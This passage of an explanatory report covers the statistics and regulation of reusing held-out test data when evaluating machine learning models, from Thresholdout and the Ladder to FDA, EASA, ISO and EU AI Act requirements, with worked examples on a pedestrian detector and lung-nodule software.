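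Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with nothing to learn. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hidden cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest relation in the training set, and let them vote on each case. No classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst could reach the hidden data only through Thresholdout, the over-fitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

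The experiment used a threshold of four percentage points, and the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much. It also used less noise than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use, which would require a very large number of hidden cases. For 20 questions, a budget of five corrections and answers within one percentage point with 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 570 million. The ordinary bound requires about 33,000 for 20 models fixed in advance.

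So Thresholdout could help the carmaker's team reuse its internal test data during tuning, when an error of a percentage point or two is tolerable. The team can't use it to show that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the threshold alone would be many times larger than that limit.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, does not need random noise. It was made for competition leaderboards, where people mostly want to know the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and the program handles each new model like this:

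1. Measure the error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published error rate by more than the step, round it to a multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A developer who submits a model with a slightly better or much worse score gets the same answer. This prevents the developer from collecting small lucky gains and combining them, as in the majority-vote attack. It also keeps the number of possible histories small. If the best error rate starts at 10% and must fall by at least a point each time, it can change at most ten times, even after thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score grows no faster than

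(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n cases. With an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

A fixed step is hard to choose, because one that suits early models may be too large for later ones. Blum and Hardt therefore give a version that sets the step from the data. It compares the new model with the best earlier one on the cases where they differ, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose the hidden set has 4,000 cases, and on 80 of them one model is right and the other wrong. The new model then needs at least nine fewer errors than the earlier one. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, since it ignores the repeated testing and the influence of earlier scores.

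They ran the majority-vote attack against this version with 4,000 scored cases and changed the attack to make it more effective. The bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. They then used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 publicly scored cases. The top ten hardly changed, so the Ladder would have made little difference to the entrants. However, little over-fitting had occurred in that contest, so it did not test how well the Ladder protects against over-fitting.

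The Ladder can lose its protection if one person uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If three of the carmaker's teams share a test set and talk to each other, they should therefore share one ladder.

### Rules for medical devices

Good medical test data are scarce, as Alexej Gossmann of the US Food and Drug Administration told the trade publication Diagnostics World (2019). *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) is about the problem of a model that its developers keep retraining after release. The group later adapted Thresholdout to the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and published the code as DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*.

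The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every decision threshold. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. One patient can affect many of the terms in the AUC because it is an average over pairs of patients, rather than over single cases like an error rate. With only 50 sick patients in the test data, changing one can move the measured AUC by up to 0.02, and the noise has to be large enough to hide this change.

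In the simulations the FDA summarises, ordinary reuse of a fairly small test set made the measured AUC substantially higher than the true one. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the reported values more uncertain. A hospital could therefore get a less biased estimate that is too imprecise to show whether a new version is better.

Gossmann also worked on a different solution with Feng and colleagues, who tell developers only whether each update passed. Instead of a plain Bonferroni correction, which would have to cover 32,767 possible models for 15 updates, their graphical procedures divide the error allowance unequally and use parts of it again:

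1. Before the first test, give each test that could happen a share of the allowance, with larger shares for the more likely ones.
2. Test the first update at its own share, and report only "pass" or "fail".
3. If the update passes, transfer its share to the tests that may follow. If it fails, that share is gone.
4. Repeat for the next update.

As with testing in a fixed order, the transfer is safe because further errors after one wrong pass don't raise the family-wise error rate. A developer who is sure that every update will pass can put the whole 5% on the first test and transfer all of it each time, which is the same as testing in a fixed order.

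Feng and colleagues also save some of the allowance by accounting for how similar the updates are. In one version, the developer writes down an exact plan for updating the model without looking at any results. The testers secretly evaluate the models this plan would produce. The closer the real updates are to the planned ones, the smaller the correction for adaptive choices can be.

In the first simulation, a developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was unacceptable. When each change was tested separately at the 10% level, at least one was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, those tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. The graphical procedures and the Bonferroni correction all kept the rate of wrong approvals to the intended 10%.

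The second simulation measured power, the ability to approve good updates. With 800 test cases and 15 tests, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average. The simplest graphical procedure approved 4.5, and the one with the written plan approved 5.5. The final AUC was about 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The procedures ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller. In that experiment, the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure, and the reusable test set contained 500 admissions.

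### Do these rules need too much data?

Feng and colleagues object that the earlier rules need "immensely large datasets" for their guarantees to be meaningful. The figures support this objection: Thresholdout needs 570 million cases, and the Ladder's formula gives several million for 20 submissions, a step of one point and a further error of at most one point. A hospital with 500 patients can't use such a guarantee, and a company that could collect millions of cases could usually collect a fresh test set each time. Engineers therefore have good reason not to use the rules in their strict form.

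Blum and Hardt prove that some error in the best score is unavoidable. With k models and n test cases, no rule can make it smaller than roughly √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. The rest of the error comes largely from protecting against developers who actively try to exploit the answers. In the experiments, looser settings worked well with 4,000 to 10,000 cases, but without a proven guarantee. Blum and Hardt also suggest that developers who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are already following something like the Ladder, which may be one reason over-fitting to test sets is often mild.

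The objection is much weaker against pass-or-fail reports with a fixed number of attempts. Going from one attempt to five takes about 1,600 more cases, a modest addition to the 2,995 needed for the first. The procedures of Feng and colleagues also worked with a few hundred cases, but they had a 10% error allowance and tested for improvements in AUC. With so few cases, even a single test on untouched data can't show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, so no reuse rule can either.

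### Small losses over many updates

A model can also get worse over several updates even if each one passes a fair test on fresh data. Suppose a hospital accepts any update that lowers the share of sick patients detected by at most two percentage points. If five updates each lower it by two points, a model that started at 90% ends at 80%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one.

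Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a series of acceptable updates can make software worse. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An update counted as acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates made the model worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.

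| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steadily declining proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented most of the bio-creep, but in the second simulation this policy let the model lose much of its gains because the model was still better than the original. Only the last policy did well in both simulations. It tests each update against all the versions approved so far, from oldest to newest, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any recent period. Feng, Emerson and Simon also tried a variant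 that increases the error allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

The strict policy delays improvements. When the proposed models improved steadily because they had more training data, it ended with a sensitivity of 95.2%, against 95.8% for approving everything. Averaged over the whole period, though, the figures were 82.5% and 92.2%, so patients would have spent longer with a worse model. If it runs indefinitely, the policy also becomes very slow to approve good updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

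Their guarantees assume the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two models changed over time, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have had 77.3%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies approval rules for changing populations.

The carmaker has some protection because its limit of 1 in 1,000 is fixed. An update that is worse than the limit is unlikely to pass, whatever the previous version was like. But if the first model had an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a series of updates could raise that rate most of the way to the limit, with each update still meeting it. The company should therefore test each update against both the fixed limit and the earlier approved versions.

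### A log of test-set use

To let an assessor discount a result for earlier use of the data, the testers should write down for each verification set:

- the maximum number of attempts and the share of the error allowance for each, before the first test;
- every run, including partial and informal ones, with the exact model and the exact cases;
- what the testers told the developers afterwards, word for word, and who heard it;
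- every label they corrected or case they removed, and whether they had already seen the model's answer;
- any other team or project that used the same cases or saw results from them.

Suppose that, according to the log, the company planned at most three attempts, and the third candidate handled all 2,995 encounters correctly. If the developers were told only that the first two candidates had failed, the assessor can accept with 95% confidence that the third's true error rate is below about 1 in 730. If the testers also gave them one of 20 descriptions after each failure, the bound is about 1 in 330. If the testers showed them the failed clips, there is no useful bound, and the assessor should treat the test set as validation data.

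If the company never fixed a maximum, the assessor can't know how many more candidates it would have tried. The assessor can avoid this problem with a standing rule that gives the first attempt half of the 5%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however long the company continues. Under this rule, if the developers heard only "fail" each time, a clean third attempt on 2,995 encounters supports a limit of about 1 in 590.

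## What do regulators and standards require?

An assessor can use rules like these to discount a third attempt, but none of the laws, guidance or standards discussed here gives a formula for doing so. Nearly all of them call for developers to keep test data separate from training data. Only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives detailed advice on testing twice against the same data, in guidance on one kind of medical software.

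The documents also differ in legal force. A law binds every company it covers. Guidance describes what an agency expects, but a company may meet the law in another way. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

### The FDA on reusing test data

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In 2012 the FDA issued guidance for computer-assisted detection software, one group of these devices. This software marks places on a scan that a doctor should look at, such as a possible lung nodule. In the current version of the guidance, from September 2022, the FDA recommends testing on data that are "independent and sequestered" from the development data. In the terms used here, these are verification data, even though people at the same company may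 hold them.

The guidance has a section on reuse. The FDA warns that an algorithm can become tuned to the test data, "implicitly or explicitly", if a company uses the same set several times. It therefore discourages reuse and encourages companies to collect new cases. A company that still wants to reuse some cases should show that this does not bias the result unreasonably. The FDA recommends that it:

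- draw the cases at random from a larger database that grows over time;
- retire cases from outdated equipment or scanning methods;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case;
- let only its assessment team see the data, and give everyone else, above all the developers, only summary results;
- log each access, with the person's name, the test conditions and the summary results.

The company should also keep an audit trail that includes tests whose results it never sent to the FDA. Otherwise it could test ten candidates and submit only the one that passed.

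The FDA gives no number for the "small, fixed limit". Suppose a company has scans from 1,000 patients with lung nodules and needs 400 for each test. If it uses each patient once, it has enough for two tests. With a limit of two uses, it has enough for five, but every patient in the fifth test will have appeared in an earlier one. The FDA also wants separate results for the cases used before and the cases never used. A clearly better score on the old cases suggests that the developers have tuned the model to them. The fifth test would have no new cases for this comparison, so the company has to keep adding cases to its database.

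The FDA's companion document, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies in which doctors read scans with and without the software. If a company has changed only how the marks look on the screen since the last test, it may be able to use the same scans with new doctors. If it has retrained the algorithm, the FDA encourages it to find new cases. Doctors can remember scans too, so the FDA recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same scans.

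All of this is advice, but a federal regulation imposes some related duties on makers of software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays, or tooth decay. They must describe in detail the test methods and data sets they specified in advance, and must test on enough cases from each important group of patients. They have no legal duty to limit reuse of the test data.

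### The 2025 draft for AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft that would extend similar advice to AI-enabled devices in general, and it goes further on tuning. A company would explain how it divided its development data and used each part. It would also report the learning rate and other hyper-parameters, the learning curves, the tuning results and how it chose any thresholds. The description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. However, the FDA's list does not include the number of candidates the developers compared.

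The FDA wants the company to write its study protocol and statistical plan before the final test and to hide the test data from the developers. It also asks companies to justify any repeated test, and tells them not to adjust the model "opportunistically" after seeing the results. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

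The statistical plan should specify how the company will control the overall chance of a wrong pass when it tests several things, but the FDA does not prescribe a method. Statisticians mostly apply corrections for multiple tests to several claims within one study, and the draft does not specify how to count an earlier failed test. The usual level is a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which gives an unacceptable model a 2.5% chance of passing, compared with the 5% used in most of the examples so far.

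The draft also warns about a way to improve a score without improving the model. Many devices have a quality filter that rejects poor images, and the strictness of the filter is a hyper-parameter. The FDA describes two imaginary phone apps for skin disease with the same diagnostic model, one of which has a stricter filter. That app may score better only because its filter throws out the difficult images. The FDA recommends counting the rejected images and recalculating the result as if the model had got all of them wrong. With invented figures for 1,000 images:

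| App | Images rejected | Wrong answers on the rest | Measured error rate | Error rate if every rejected image counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 100 | 45 of 900 | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| Lenient filter | 20 | 78 of 980 | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The worst-case calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since the model would have got some of the rejected images right. But a team that tuned the filter on the measured error rate alone would probably make it reject too many images. A carmaker could make the same mistake with an anomaly detector like SMIRK's.

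This guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version only on its B-list of lower-priority documents. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has since made it a top priority for the following twelve months. Companies can already use the draft to see what reviewers are likely to ask, but even the final version will not be binding.

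### Changes planned in advance

A company that retrains its model every few months can't easily prepare a new submission each time. In the United States it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the current guidance for AI software dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts:

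1. A description of the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining on scans from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, testing with pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The company can then release changes without a new submission, as long as they fit the authorised plan. A change outside the plan may need one. The guidance itself is not binding.

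The plan is a good place to address test-set reuse because the company writes it before any updated models exist. It could state the maximum number of tests, each test's data source and share of the error allowance, and what the developers will be told after each test. The FDA does not prescribe how to divide the allowance. A plan can't cover an unforeseen repair, which is often what a company needs after a failed test.

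The guidance builds on ten principles called Good Machine Learning Practice, which the FDA, Health Canada and the UK medicines regulator published in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, issued its own version in January 2025. One principle is to keep training and test sets independent, accounting for links through shared patients, equipment and hospitals. The principles are not binding and include no rules on logging or the number of tests.

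### Aviation

Engineers who write ordinary aircraft software can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. They follow a V-shaped process, breaking the requirements into smaller ones and then testing the pieces of code as they combine them. This approach does not work for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore added a process called learning assurance, which it set out in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. The process is W-shaped because the team verifies the model twice, once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. In outline, the team has to:

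1. derive requirements for the model and its data from those of the whole system, and define the conditions in which the model will operate;
2. collect the data, check them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets;
3. choose the type of model, the loss function and the hyper-parameters, and train the model;
4. verify the trained model on the test data;
5. convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify the converted version;
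6. have someone independently verify the data and the learning process.

EASA expects the applicant to document how it set the hyper-parameters and the results of training. It also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model might perform on new data than on its training data, and the applicant checks this bound on the test set. EASA's concept paper does not set a fixed limit on the number of tests or include a correction for repeated testing.

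It is hard to calculate a useful upper bound on a model's true error rate. For one model fixed in advance and 10,000 independent test cases, a standard formula gives a bound 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence, which is far too loose for a rare failure. Researchers have tried to calculate bounds from the training data and the size of the weights instead. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research consortium that examined these methods for EASA, warns that some such measures get worse as models do better on new data. A team that tuned its hyper-parameters to improve one of these measures could end up with a worse model.

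The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It tried out methods on three aviation tasks:

| Task | Aim |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | At most 10% of words wrong, in spite of noise and accents |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between a drone and other aircraft | Reproduce existing tables of correct actions completely |

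The collision task is unusual because the tables already contain the right answers. Engineers can check the network against every entry, so they don't need a held-out sample to estimate how often it is wrong. They do need one for the speech and damage tasks, where the consortium found no single method that could show whether a data set was complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect this, and none of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of them. An expert always had to interpret the results. The consortium also lists badly chosen data splits among the common mistakes in practice.

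Some of its advice makes it harder to keep data sets separate. It recommends using the trained model's behaviour to find and fill gaps in the data set. An applicant would need to do this on validation data and save the test set for later.

Neither the concept paper nor the consortium's report is binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards rules that applicants could rely on. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in late 2025, so applicants should check its status before basing a project on it.

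### Road vehicles

Several voluntary standards apply to the carmaker's pedestrian detector. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera model that misses a person in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI components. It covers the component's whole life, from safety requirements and data sets to the safety argument and monitoring on the road.

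Under ISO 21448, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and aim to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. If a held-out test shows that a detector misses people pushing bicycles, that situation moves from unknown to known, and the team can work on it. The team then needs data from new drives to estimate how many hazards are still unknown.

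Under ISO/PAS 8800, data sets have their own safety requirements, and developers are expected to keep test data separate from training and validation data. It does not limit the number of tests or prescribe a correction for repeated testing. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for material that is not yet a full international standard. The binding legal requirement in Europe is type approval, in which an authority assesses a new type of vehicle and its systems before approving it for sale, so a carmaker would use ISO/PAS 8800 mainly to support its safety case.

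### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and a company that fails in its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also document its choices about how to collect and prepare the data. Under Article 15, the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state its accuracy.

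Other parts of the Act matter more for repeated testing. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds the company set beforehand. The technical file must include the main design choices, test logs and all test reports, with dates and signatures. An assessor should therefore be able to see the failed tests. These articles don't limit the number of failed tests or specify whether developers may look at the test cases.

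According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these products include medical devices that need an outside assessment. The Act's duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new rules under vehicle and aviation law.

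### The requirements compared

| Document | Hidden test set? | Record of tuning? | Reuse limited? | Statistical correction? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, detection software | Yes | Yes, in summary, with a history of data use | Discouraged, with a small fixed limit per case | For several claims, method left open | Final guidance, not binding |
| FDA, AI devices | Yes | Yes, including hyper-parameters and tuning results | Repeated tests need a justification | Overall error controlled, method left open | Draft guidance |
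| Good Machine Learning Practice | Independent, not expressly hidden | No | No | No | Principles, not binding |
| EASA concept paper | Separate, with independent verification | Yes | No | No, but asks for a generalisation bound | Guidance, not binding |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Separate, not expressly hidden | Development documented | No | No | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Independent, not expressly hidden | Design choices and test logs | No | No | Binding law, high-risk duties postponed |

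Companies are therefore not legally required to follow the most specific advice on reuse, and the binding law leaves the question to whoever assesses the file.

### One detector after two failed tests

Suppose a company makes software that finds lung nodules on CT scans and wants to sell it in the United States and the European Union. It has to show that the software finds more than 90% of nodules. It tests on 400 patients with one nodule each and accepts a 2.5% chance of passing software that falls short of that target, so the software may miss at most 28 nodules.

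The first candidate misses 37 nodules and the second misses 31. After each failure, the developers look at the missed nodules and retrain. For the third test, the company keeps 200 of the old patients and adds 200 new ones.

| Patients | Nodules missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 used before | 6 | 97.0% |
| 200 new | 19 | 90.5% |
| All 400 | 25 | 93.8% |

The total is comfortably within the limit of 28 misses. It would still pass if the company corrected for three attempts by dividing the 2.5% equally among them, which would lower the limit to 25. But that correction assumes that the developers learned only that an attempt had failed, and these developers also studied the scans.

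The FDA's advice would expose the problem in two ways. First, the company has retrained the algorithm, so the FDA would encourage it to use new cases, and its access log would show that the developers had seen the old ones. Second, the separate results are suspicious, because a gap this large would arise only about one time in a hundred if the software were equally good on both groups. The new patients alone provide little evidence for the claim, because the software could miss at most 11 of the 200 and it missed 19. The FDA's reviewers would have good reason to reject the claim, and the company would probably have to collect data from a few hundred more patients.

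In the European Union, once the high-risk duties apply, the company would show its file to a notified body, a private organisation that checks devices under EU law. The file would contain three signed test reports, the last meeting a threshold set in advance. The Act does not require separate results for old and new patients, but a careful assessor could argue that the old scans no longer allow an independent evaluation and ask for separate results or more data. Another assessor could accept the 25 misses in 400. The same software could therefore need a new study in one market and pass without one in the other.

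### Cost and scarce data

One objection to using medical cases only once is that good ones are scarce. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, a company would need about 40,000 consecutive scans to find 400 sick patients, and experts would then have to label them. The FDA acknowledges in its detection guidance that such data are hard to acquire, which is partly why it allows controlled reuse.

The FDA also offers ways to reduce the amount of data needed. Companies may enrich the test set with extra sick patients or difficult cases, but they may not choose cases by how well the software handles them. Results from an enriched set might not match ordinary practice, and the FDA suggests reporting them alongside results for consecutive patients. Each subgroup needs enough cases for an estimate with a confidence interval, but it needs enough to prove a claim only if the company makes one. If a new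 version finds more abnormalities than the old one on the same test data, without more false alarms, the company might not need a new study with doctors.

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can learn patterns specific to one place. A European company may therefore have to collect a second test set even if it has not yet used the first.

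A small company may also struggle to set up a firewall when the same five people build and test the model. The FDA compares the firewall to the committees that monitor clinical trials, whose members keep interim results from the people running the trial. Hiring an outside laboratory to hold the data may be cheaper than adding staff, and it also makes the separation easier to prove.

The FDA's guidance also allows other approaches, and companies can discuss their plans with the agency before they start. A company with few test patients could use such a meeting to propose testing its model a fixed number of times and learning only whether it passed or failed each time. It would be too late to propose this for the same patients once the model had failed twice and the company had closely examined the nodules the model missed.
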